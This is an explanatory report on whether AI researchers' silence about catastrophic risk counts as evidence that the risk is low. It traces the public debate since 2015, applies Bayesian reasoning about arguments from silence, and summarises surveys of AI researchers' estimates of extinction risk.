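# Is practitioner silence about catastrophic AI risk evidence that the risk is low?

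## The inference from silence and how it entered the AI debate

An argument from silence is an inference that something is not so because a source that would have mentioned it did not. A historian makes one by doubting that a battle happened because no chronicler of the period wrote about it. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the argument is that if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, the people who build it would be telling everyone, and since most of them say little about it, the danger is probably small. This is a sensible enough way for an outsider to reason, since few people can judge a machine learning paper for themselves. People who live below a dam reason in much the same way when they assume it is safe because its engineers have raised no alarm.

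In this report, a practitioner is someone who researches or builds AI systems for a living, in a university or a company. In 2015 that definition excluded Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, whose warnings set off much of the argument, and their critics stressed this. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Biased hiring software and a stock market crash fall outside this definition. In *FAQ*, Katja Grace (2025) reports using similar wording in her repeated surveys of AI researchers: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". She made the wording broader than extinction to cover scenarios that effectively end humanity but leave some people alive.

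### The premises

Written out, the inference has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Search: practitioners have looked into whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Recognition: if the hazard were real, the practitioners who looked would recognise it.
3. Disclosure: practitioners who recognised it would say so.
4. Transmission: outsiders would hear them.
5. Practitioners say little about any such hazard.
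6. So the risk is probably low.

Before outsiders hear a warning about a real hazard, someone must look for the hazard, recognize it and disclose it, and the warning must then reach them. A failure at any of these steps produces silence even if the hazard is real. A researcher who has spent ten years on speech recognition may never have thought about extinction. A colleague who did may have kept her suspicion to herself, or voiced it at a workshop that no journalist attended.

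Premise 5 is a factual claim about what practitioners say, and a survey can check it. Most of the public argument since 2015 has been about that premise. The conclusion includes "probably" because silence is evidence but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely practitioners are to stay silent about a safe technology than about a dangerous one.

### What people count as silence

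Writers who make the argument use at least four different things as evidence that practitioners are not worried.

The weakest evidence of this kind is silence about catastrophic risk in technical papers. A paper on image segmentation has no section for views on human extinction, so their absence reveals almost nothing about what its authors believe.

A practitioner is silent in the ordinary sense if they never speak publicly about catastrophic AI risk, whether in interviews or by writing or signing open letters. This silence is stronger evidence than a technical paper's failure to mention the risk, because a worried person could have spoken up in any of these ways. But a silent practitioner may firmly believe AI is safe, be privately afraid, or never have considered the question.

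Researchers can also rank catastrophic risk below other worries without dismissing it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and the paper presents this as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive. But because the question allowed only one answer, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and sees mass unemployment as nearly certain may well name unemployment. The blogger Scott Alexander drew a similar distinction in a Slate Star Codex post about an earlier survey, in which 41% of respondents called work on badly aligned AI goals less valuable than work on other problems in the field and 22% called it much less valuable. His charitable reading was that these researchers still considered major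 problems with AI goals plausible.

Open denial is different from silence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and in 2023 the chief AI scientist at Meta, called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He told TIME for its profile *Yann LeCun*, "I could stay silent, but it's not so much my style."

Yann LeCun's public denial of the risk is testimony, not silence. A listener can ask for his reasons, check them, and compare them with those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him and disagree. A silent researcher offers no reasons, so anyone arguing from silence has to guess what that researcher would have said if worried. Inferring low risk from a denial also requires fewer assumptions. The listener must assume that LeCun has looked into the risk, would be able to recognize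 it, and is sincere, but not that worried researchers would speak up. Ten public denials and the silence of ten thousand researchers are therefore separate pieces of evidence, and summarizing both as "the experts aren't worried" hides how little anyone has learned about what the ten thousand think.

### 2015: duelling lists

The inference became common in journalism in early 2015, after Musk, Hawking and Gates had all voiced fears about AI and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines much smarter than people might go wrong. In January, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* granted that some researchers in the field were extremely concerned, but said they were "in the extreme minority". Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), published shortly afterwards,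 states the inference in nearly its plainest form. The writer had questioned several machine learning specialists and explained the choice: "If anyone knows whether it's time to panic, it's these researchers."

The evidence in that article did include silence. The writer asked Vicarious, an AI startup, what time and resources it devoted to guarding against superintelligence, and reported that the company was doing nothing about it and did not have it on its radar. The writer found this reassuring, but it is at least as good a sign that Vicarious had not examined the question closely, in which case the search premise fails and the company's lack of concern is very weak evidence that the risk is low. The writer closes by asking why anyone should let Gates persuade them otherwise if the people nearest the research treat superintelligence as a low-priority topic. This question treats giving the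 topic low priority as equivalent to denying the risk.

In May the technologist Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers without being one, asked the question directly in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. None of the three famous worriers, he observed, had worked substantially on AI as far as he knew. He then quoted four people who had:

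- Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that the dystopian picture confuses intelligence with autonomy.
- Michael Littman of Brown University accepted near-term dangers, such as trading algorithms crashing the economy, but thought it unrealistic that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people.
- LeCun remarked that most of the people who asked him about an AI removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers.
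- Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience.

All four researchers stated their views, so Naam's post is not strictly an argument from silence. It becomes one in its unstated step from those four to the whole field, which assumes that a substantial group of worried researchers would have spoken up by now. Littman and Ng were also answering a somewhat different question, because the danger Bostrom had in mind requires a very capable system pursuing a badly specified objective, not a conscious machine.

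Alexander replied later that month with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex. He complained that Naam and the magazine writers kept quoting the same handful of sceptics, and he published a counter-list. To qualify, a person had to work in AI, have made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term "singularity" (a runaway growth in machine intelligence), and be either a full professor at a good university with highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist at a big company. Ten living researchers qualified, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning. Alexander added Alan Turing and I. J. Good from an earlier generation.

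The list was enough to refute the claim that no real AI researcher worried about the risk. But because it included only people who had spoken out, it could not show whether they made up a fifth of the field or a five-hundredth, so the claim that they were an "extreme minority" could still be true. The criteria for inclusion were also loose. The list included the roboticist Hans Moravec even though he welcomes the prospect of robots as humanity's heirs.

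A quotation from Russell in Alexander's post weakens the inference more than the list of names does. Russell had written that senior people with no public record of concern "are privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". If so, some of the people who were publicly silent in 2015 were privately worried, and the disclosure premise was already doubtful. His claim deserves somewhat less weight because it is one man's report of private conversations, and he sat on the advisory boards of two organisations that study such risks. It is still evidence of private concern, which quoting a few sceptics could not reveal.

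Alexander doubted that there was much of a controversy. The sceptics, he wrote, kept saying that human-level AI is nowhere near and that banning research would be idiotic. The leading worriers agreed with both points. LeCun had even said that an AI uprising, though very unlikely and very distant, still called for thought and precautionary measures. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on the worried side, Krakovna (2015) summarised the two sides as agreeing that hype is bad and research into the risks is good. That reading suited the institute, but it helps explain how writers on opposite sides could both quote LeCun.

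### 2016: Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Etzioni, one of Naam's four. AAAI reserves the title of fellow for people who have made significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Its only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows, or 41%, replied.

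| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline stating that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. To reach that conclusion, he counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and added the bottom two rows together. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeated the total, reporting that 92% of the experts thought superintelligence was beyond that horizon.

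Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni's only question asked when superintelligence would arrive, without mentioning a threat, yet he reported the answers as opinions about danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was therefore counted as unworried. Bostrom would have been too, because he thought the researchers in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni could instead have added up the top three rows of the results and run the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. A hazard can also be serious even if it is far off, and they wrote that by Etzioni's logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change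 as well.

They added that Bostrom had asked about danger. In his survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is limited evidence of concern about catastrophe, because "on balance bad" is much milder than catastrophic and only 29 of the 100 responded, as Walsh (2017) mentions in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. Walsh, an AI researcher who ran a larger survey of his own, found the question in Etzioni's poll rather ambiguous and the answer options too coarse to support many conclusions.

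Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he maintained that scientists should assess statements about AI risk against data. He did not defend inferring how dangerous AI is from when it is expected to arrive. Inverse reported that he called malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a horizon of 50 to 100 years, so he seems to have disagreed with Russell more about urgency than about whether the hazard could exist.

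### From "nobody" to "a quiet majority"

Walsh names Hinton among the fellows who answered Etzioni in 2016. Whatever answer he chose, Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak out about the dangers of AI, as VentureBeat reported. Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals among the signatories. Bengio also signed. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), he had worried that "crazy people" who believed claims of extreme danger might target researchers like him.

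After the statement, nobody could plausibly say that the builders of AI were silent, and the appeal shifted to the silence of those who had not signed. A week later, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He stated this doubt openly and gave some reasons for it. He also relayed a remark by the computer scientist Chris Manning that the AI community has "a large, quiet majority" who build useful software and do not share the fears of the loud AI safety crowd. That may be true, but if the majority is quiet, Manning needs some other way of knowing what its members think, and Ng did not supply one.

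The obvious way to find out what practitioners think is to ask them, which Grace has done in four surveys since 2016. She wrote in October 2025 that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that if they were right, this would be "a strong reason for the public to be reassured". She thinks the claim is false, because the median respondent in her 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more.

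So Grace, whose surveys are regularly cited by those worried about AI risk, accepts the form of the inference and disputes premise 5. Alexander had done the same with his list, and Dafoe and Russell with their title. Even before the 2015 articles, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) began its discussion of whether to worry with "Let's start with expert opinion."

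Grace's concession may be too generous. If no one in a field is worried, that is strongly reassuring only when its members have looked into the hazard, could have recognised it, and would have felt free to say so. Alexander had doubts about the second condition in 2015. He saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood the case for a sudden takeoff, in which machine intelligence grows too fast for anyone to respond, or knew the technical work on the problem.

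## How much silence is worth as evidence

Practitioners' silence is evidence against a hazard only if they would be more likely to speak up if the hazard were real than if it were not. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a new observation should change confidence in a claim.

### The likelihood ratio

Let H be the claim that the hazard is real, and S the observation that practitioners are silent about it. The prior, P(H), is the probability someone gives H before considering the silence. The posterior, P(H | S), read as "the probability of H given S", is the probability they should give H afterwards. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a card drawn from a full deck. The chance that it is the ace of hearts is 1 in 52, but a player who glimpses that the card is red should raise this to 1 in 26, because only half the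 deck is red.

There are two ways to calculate the probability that H and S are both true. One can multiply P(S) by P(H | S), or multiply P(H) by P(S | H). The answers must be equal, and dividing both by P(S) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(H | S) = P(H) × P(S | H) / P(S)

So the posterior is lower than the prior exactly when P(S | H) is lower than P(S). The overall chance of silence, P(S), is a weighted average of its chance with the hazard and its chance without it:

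P(S) = P(H) × P(S | H) + P(not H) × P(S | not H)

P(S) is a weighted average of P(S | H) and P(S | not H), and anyone unsure about H gives some weight to both, so the average lies between them. P(S | H) is therefore below the average exactly when silence is more likely without the hazard than with it. If the two probabilities are equal, silence doesn't change the probability of H.

To find out how large the change is, it helps to switch from probabilities to odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Writing out Bayes' theorem for H and again for not H, and dividing one by the other, removes P(S) and leaves:

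posterior odds = prior odds × P(S | H) / P(S | not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio of silence. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them. People who agree on the ratio can still disagree about the risk if they started with different estimates. With a ratio of 0.5, someone who began at 10% would go to about 5%, and someone who began at 50% would go to about 33%.

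### Bear tracks and untested drugs

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Stephens thinks it is usually wrong. In one of his examples, tracks in the snow around a cabin are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has, so snow without tracks is some evidence that no bear came. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) similarly argues that the arguments from ignorance that logic textbooks present as fallacies are legitimate in form but weak.

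Stephens attaches conditions to his conclusion, though, and they matter more for AI than the conclusion does. The person in the cabin must consider everything else they know. If a friend staying there always covers up bear tracks, the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear has visited, so smooth snow is not evidence that no bear came. Likewise, if an employer forbade staff to discuss hazards, their silence would not be evidence that the risk was low.

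The person must also have looked. Someone who never goes to the window sees no tracks whether or not there are any, so not having seen any is no evidence. Stephens applies this to medicine: if nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of any known side effects is not even slight evidence that the drug is harmless.

Silence about catastrophic AI risk is evidence that the risk is low only if practitioners have examined the hazard and outsiders have listened for their warnings. Listening is easy enough to do by reading the news or attending conferences. But if an outsider listened carefully to ten thousand researchers for ten years, and none of them had ever studied the question, their silence would be no better evidence of safety than an untested drug's clean record.

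Looking is also useless if the searcher could not detect the thing. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) uses Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to see. Astronomers would report no teapot whether or not it was there, so the likelihood ratio of their silence is 1. Unlike the bear example, which concerns the search link, this one concerns recognition.

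People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe sometimes say that they have never heard a good argument that it will. This is closely related to the argument from silence, and it also requires considering everything one knows. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) proves that never having heard a good argument for a claim can be legitimate evidence against it. The proof starts from a person who is unsure how many good arguments for the claim exist. The more there are, the more likely the claim is to be true, and the less likely the person is to have found none so far. Finding none therefore suggests that there are few, which lowers the probability of the claim. The same reasoning also works against the opposite claim. Someone who has also never heard a good argument that advanced AI will be safe needs to weigh both absences, and Eva and Hartmann say that a person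 who counts only one of them is generally guilty of "selective epistemic vision".

### Fossils, potsherds and lost books

Stephens acknowledges that his proof gives only the direction of the change, not its size. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, considers this a serious gap, because Bayes' theorem needs numerical inputs to produce a number. The philosophers Elliott Sober and Timothy McGrew built models that show which numbers matter.

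Sober wrote about fossils. If two species had a common ancestor, intermediate forms once existed, so failing to find their fossils is evidence that the species have separate origins, but very weak evidence because fossils are rare and hard to find. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, adapted the model to archaeology and compared the two fields. Suppose a searcher has a 10% chance of finding a trace that exists, and there is a 10% chance that a stray trace exists even if the hypothesis is false. Finding nothing is then only 1.1 times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. In a careful excavation, the chance of finding an existing trace may be 80%, which raises the ratio to nearly 5. Inverted to match the likelihood ratio of silence, these figures are about 0.91 and 0.22.

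This is why archaeologists accept arguments from silence that palaeontologists distrust. In the early 1930s the excavator of Et-Tell, the site most scholars identified with the biblical city of Ai, reported no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. People who live in a place for a generation leave broken pots everywhere, so her result convinced many scholars that the conquest described in the Book of Joshua had not happened there. But as Wallach stresses, such a result holds only for the place where someone dug. For years, researchers at many sites found no sign of people in the Americas before about 13,500 years ago and concluded that nobody had arrived earlier, but later discoveries at other sites have strongly challenged that conclusion. Similarly, a reader who follows twenty AI researchers online can draw conclusions from silence only about that group.

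McGrew wrote about historical writing, which is closer to the AI case because it involves people who may or may not mention something. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* sets out McGrew's method. The historian estimates the chance that a writer would have noticed the event, the chance that a writer who noticed it would have recorded it, and the chance that the record would have survived. Multiplying these gives the approximate probability that evidence would exist today if the event had happened. If each chance is 0.9, silence should move a historian from 50% to 79% confidence that the event did not happen. If each is 0.67, confidence stays below 60%.

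McGrew pointed out that such an argument can be arbitrarily strong, because the chance of silence about a real event can in principle be arbitrarily close to zero. He thought that historians seldom get near that. Duncan cites two demanding conditions from a 1966 article by the philosopher John Lange: the author meant to list every event of the kind in question, and could not have overlooked this one. A bishop's list of the churches in his diocese might meet both conditions, but a machine learning paper fails the first because its author didn't set out to list the dangers of the technology.

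Milstead also applies the method to second-hand silence. Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own book is lost, so Cassels relied on the later historian Eusebius, who never mentions Papias referring to either Gospel. The argument therefore depends on six probabilities, three each for Papias and Eusebius, and if each is 0.6 the silence has almost no force. Most people are in Cassels's position on AI. They read journalists rather than researchers, and infer from the journalists' silence that the researchers are silent too.

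### "I would have heard by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has worked out when this kind of second-hand inference is reliable. In an article for the Illinois Times, he describes telling a friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend denied it, saying he would have heard about it. Goldberg thinks the same reasoning works for the Eiffel Tower, where anyone who hasn't heard that it collapsed can assume it is standing. The difference is that every news outlet would report the collapse at once, whereas few had covered the slow decline in poverty.

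Goldberg uses the term "coverage" for having a source that would find out about a matter and report it in time. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists the five conditions he requires, which correspond fairly well to the four links.

| Goldberg's condition | What it means for AI | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | There are practitioners who study whether AI could cause a catastrophe | Search |
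| Reliable coverage | They would find a real hazard, know it for what it is and report it | Search, recognition and disclosure |
| Sufficient interval | They have had time to do this, and the report has had time to spread | All four |
| Silence | The hearer has come across no such report | None; this is premise 5 |
| Receptivity | The hearer would have received a report if there had been one | Transmission |

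Reliable coverage depends on three links that can fail for unrelated reasons. People in one field might be willing to speak up instantly about a danger but never have looked for one. People in another might have looked and become alarmed, but signed confidentiality agreements. Goldberg's list would correctly mark both fields as unreliable, but anyone trying to fix the problem would need to know which link had failed.

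The list of premises, however, has no separate premise about time, and Goldberg is right to make time a condition. If a hazard first appeared in a system trained last month, people may not have tested for it yet, let alone reported it in the press. Axel Gelfert, another philosopher, added that a report must spread beyond whoever first obtains it. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree, and think Goldberg's conditions already imply this. Their example is a national news agency that relies on a global one, which relies on reporters in the field.

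Goldberg offers his conditions as sufficient for knowledge, which is a high standard. Silence about the Eiffel Tower meets it because people in Paris can see whether the tower is standing, but nobody can observe a future loss of human control, so silence about catastrophic AI risk almost certainly doesn't. Silence that doesn't give us knowledge can still be evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is.

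### A worked example

Suppose someone's prior that the hazard is real is 10%. Suppose also that if it is not real, there is a 5% chance that practitioners raise a false alarm that outsiders hear, and so a 95% chance of silence.

If the hazard is real, outsiders hear a warning only if all four links hold. Suppose each link has a 0.9 probability of holding if the earlier links have held, as in McGrew's method. For disclosure, this means that practitioners who have found and recognised the hazard will say so nine times in ten. Because the figures are conditional, they can be multiplied even if the links affect one another. The chance of a warning is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, so the chance of silence is about 0.34. Dividing 0.34 by 0.95 gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.36. Prior odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 25, a posterior probability of about 3.9%.

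If each link holds with probability 0.5, a warning gets through only about 6% of the time. The probability of silence is then about 0.94 if the hazard is real and 0.95 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 and the posterior is 9.9%, so the silence is practically no evidence about the hazard.

| Probability that each link holds | Chance of a warning if the hazard is real | Likelihood ratio of silence | Posterior from a 10% prior |
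|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96% | 0.04 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 0.20 | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.36 | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.62 | 6.5% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0.80 | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.99 | 9.9% |

The evidence weakens quickly as the links become less reliable. If each link holds with probability 0.7, silence reduces a 10% risk only to 8.2%. One unreliable link is enough to make silence weak evidence, even when the other three are strong. If three hold with probability 0.99 and the fourth with probability 0.1, the posterior is 9.6%. So showing that AI researchers are brilliant or honest does not help much if there is serious doubt about whether they have looked into the risk.

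The example allows false alarms only if the hazard is not real, but people could also raise an alarm about a real hazard for bad reasons. If they raise such alarms 5% of the time whether or not the hazard is real, independently of the four links, the 5% cancels out. The likelihood ratio is then the chance that at least one link fails, 0.34 in the strong case and 0.94 in the weak one, and the posteriors change only slightly, to 3.7% and 9.4%. This also removes an oddity in the simpler version, in which silence becomes very slight evidence that the hazard is real once the chance of a genuine warning drops below 5%.

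Even the 3.9% posterior may not be low in any sense that matters. It is about a 1 in 26 chance of human extinction or something comparable. It is also not far below 5%, the median answer in Grace's 2023 survey, which people worried about AI risk cite as a reason for alarm. A listener can therefore accept that silence lowers the estimated risk by more than half without accepting the argument from silence's conclusion that the risk is probably low.

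All of these figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones directly. The philosopher Michael Strevens raised a related objection to Sober's analysis of fossils. According to Wallach, Strevens argued that the absence of fossils is not objective evidence, because the likelihoods depend on assumptions about which scientists can reasonably disagree, such as where the missing species lived and how well their bones survived. The objection is stronger for AI. Someone who thinks a worried researcher would certainly speak will interpret the same silence differently from someone who thinks she would keep quiet to protect her job.

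That is a good reason not to quote 3.9% as an estimate of anything, and to investigate the links. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, defends a similar view for the sciences of the deep past, where researchers appeal to missing evidence even though they did not much expect to find any. He thinks these appeals are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating the surrounding assumptions. For AI, those assumptions are the four links, and some of them can be studied through surveys or by looking at what happened with earlier hazards.

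### Fifty silent people

The example treated practitioners as a single source. There are many thousands of them, but their combined silence is not necessarily strong evidence that the risk is low.

Silence from many practitioners can be strong evidence that the risk is low, even if each is unlikely to speak out. If each of 50 practitioners had only a 10% chance of speaking out about a real hazard, and they decided independently, the probability that all 50 would stay silent is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With the same 10% prior and 5% chance of a false alarm as before, their joint silence would reduce the risk to about 0.06%.

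Now suppose that all 50 follow one norm, such as a professional habit of leaving speculation about the far future to philosophers. There is a 10% chance that the norm permits speaking, in which case they all speak, and a 90% chance that it does not, in which case none do. Each person is as likely to speak as before, but the probability that all 50 stay silent is now 90%, the same as for one person, and their silence lowers the risk only from 10% to 9.5%. An observer who saw only that all 50 were silent could not tell whether they had decided independently or followed a shared norm.

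Real groups are somewhere in between. If the 50 work at five companies, ten at each, and everyone follows their employer's policy, they count as five independent sources. The chance that all 50 stay silent is then 59%, and the posterior is about 6.5%.

Even a suspicion that the silence has a shared cause also limits how much evidence more silent people can add. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some common pressure would silence everyone, and an 80% chance that they decide independently. The probability that everyone stays silent about a real hazard is then at least 20%, however many people there are. The estimated risk falls to 2.3% whether fifty practitioners are silent or ten thousand. Chris Manning's "large, quiet majority" of AI developers may well be large, but past a certain point its value as evidence depends on whether its members are quiet for separate reasons, not on its size.

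Silence about AI risk is only partial, since hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The same arithmetic still works if each person counts as separate evidence. Suppose every practitioner would speak out with probability 10% if the hazard is real and 5% if it is not, and that they decide independently. Each person who speaks doubles the odds that the hazard is real (0.10 / 0.05), and each person who stays silent multiplies them by about 0.95 (0.90 / 0.95). It takes thirteen silent people to cancel one speaker. In a group of 50, three speakers would multiply the odds by 0.63 overall, which is mildly reassuring, and four would multiply them by 1.33, which is mildly alarming.

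Even if most researchers in a field have said nothing, the field's behaviour can still be, on balance, evidence of danger. Whether it is depends on how many people would speak out about a hazard that did not exist, which is hard to know. Those who speak out, like those who stay silent, may also be influenced by the same thing, such as a widely read book.

### Silence from someone with a motive to deny

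The calculations so far leave out what practitioners want the public to believe. Including it can reverse the inference. If someone accuses their partner of having an affair and the partner says nothing, the silence is strong evidence of guilt, because an innocent partner would have denied it. Young and colleagues built a model of such cases and tested it on people.

Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable comes with a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The network contains:

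- the hypothesis, which is true or false;
- the source's expertise, high or low;
- the source's belief about the hypothesis, which depends on the truth and on expertise;
- the direction of the source's bias, for or against the hypothesis;
- the intensity of that bias;
- the accuracy constraints, meaning how important it is in the setting for what the source says to be accurate;
- the source's testimony, which is "true", "false" or nothing.

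An expert believes the truth, and a source with no expertise has no belief. A source with little bias says what they believe, as does a strongly biased source whose belief suits them. A strongly biased source who believes something unwelcome lies if accuracy matters little in the setting, but says nothing if it matters a lot. A listener who knows that the source was biased towards denying a claim can therefore infer from their silence that they probably could not deny it honestly.

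Suppose a source has a strong motive to deny a claim, would be penalized for lying, and has a 50% chance of knowing whether the claim is true. If the claim is true, the source will stay silent whether or not they know. If it is false, they will stay silent only if they don't know, which is half the time. Silence is therefore twice as likely if the claim is true (a likelihood ratio of 2), so a listener who gave the claim a 10% probability should raise it to about 18%.

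In the main experiment, 325 British participants read eight short dialogues in which a politician in an imaginary country ignored a question about recent tax reforms. Young and colleagues varied the politician, the setting and the question. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of the governing party with no role in finance. The setting was either parliament, where lying was illegal, or the street, where a journalist asked the question. The question was either whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth, which the politician would like to confirm, or whether they had worsened its debt, which the politician would like to deny. After each dialogue, participants rated from 0 to 100 what a listener should believe.

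The participants reasoned much as the network predicted. Silence about the good news and silence about the bad news each made them think the reforms had failed. The effect was stronger for the finance minister than for the junior politician, and stronger in parliament than in the street. A separate group of 49 people had estimated how biased, expert and constrained each politician would be, and Young and colleagues fed those estimates into the network. The resulting predictions accounted for 98.14% of the variation in the average answers. This is a very close fit, but there were only eight averages, and it does not mean that the network could predict any one participant's answer.

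The other experiment did not go so well. Its 185 participants read about Keith, who said nothing when asked directly whether his colleague Carl had committed some misdemeanour, such as embezzling money. In different versions, Keith was Carl's close friend or his enemy, worked with him every day or rarely saw him at work, and was asked at an official enquiry or at a company party. A programming error also removed some participants at random partway through.

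As predicted, the friend's silence made participants more confident that Carl was guilty, and the enemy's silence was less incriminating. But the enemy's silence should have counted most in Carl's favour when Keith knew him well and was speaking at the enquiry, and participants instead gave it more weight when Keith hardly saw Carl or was at the party. Young and colleagues suggest that participants thought of loyalty, and that Keith may have kept quiet for fear that his co-workers would punish him for getting one of their own into trouble. They tried adding loyalty to the network but could not find a version that reproduced the results.

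Some of this applies to AI companies. A company that sells AI has a commercial motive to deny that its systems could cause a catastrophe, and its staff know more about those systems than outsiders do. If a legislator asked its chief executive under oath whether the company's researchers thought its next model might escape human control, and the executive changed the subject, listeners would be right to become more worried. The case would be much like that of the finance minister in parliament. Young and colleagues think evasions such as "no comment" should usually count as silence.

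The experiments fit ordinary corporate silence much less well, because every source in both had ignored a direct question. A company that publishes nothing about extinction has not evaded a question if nobody asked one. Vicarious answered candidly when a journalist did ask, saying that it was doing nothing about superintelligence. A company that refuses to answer may also have an ordinary reason. Young and colleagues mention legal proceedings and total bans on speech, either of which could keep a company quiet whether or not its product was dangerous. The direction of the bias is not always clear either, since a company might gain from talk of danger if it made the product sound powerful.

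The most important difference between a worried employee and the company is that the employee has no wish to deny the hazard. She resembles Keith the enemy, who wants to make an accusation but may fear what his colleagues will do. The network's predictions failed in that case.

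## What AI researchers say, and where they are quiet

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that practitioners say little about catastrophic AI risk (premise 5). Since 2023, two teams have each surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and the answers look contradictory.

### A probability of extinction

In October 2023 Grace's group, AI Impacts, sent a survey to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the group paid people to take part. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but the figures describe what researchers thought two years earlier, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

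Participants got two questions that mentioned extinction. In one, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and split 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was picked at random from three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

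| What respondents gave a probability for | Number who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 51% |

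In the last row, the median answer from people asked about extinction through losing control of AI is double the median from people asked about extinction from AI in general. But losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Most respondents probably had no settled estimate before they opened the survey.

The researchers' answers also varied widely around the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the general question for an audience at Harvard, gives the researchers' mean answer as 16.2%. That is more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

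Public alarm about AI grew a great deal between the summer of 2022, when AI Impacts ran its previous survey, and October 2023. Over the same period, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, as in 2016. If researchers had simply been repeating the news, their estimates should have risen.

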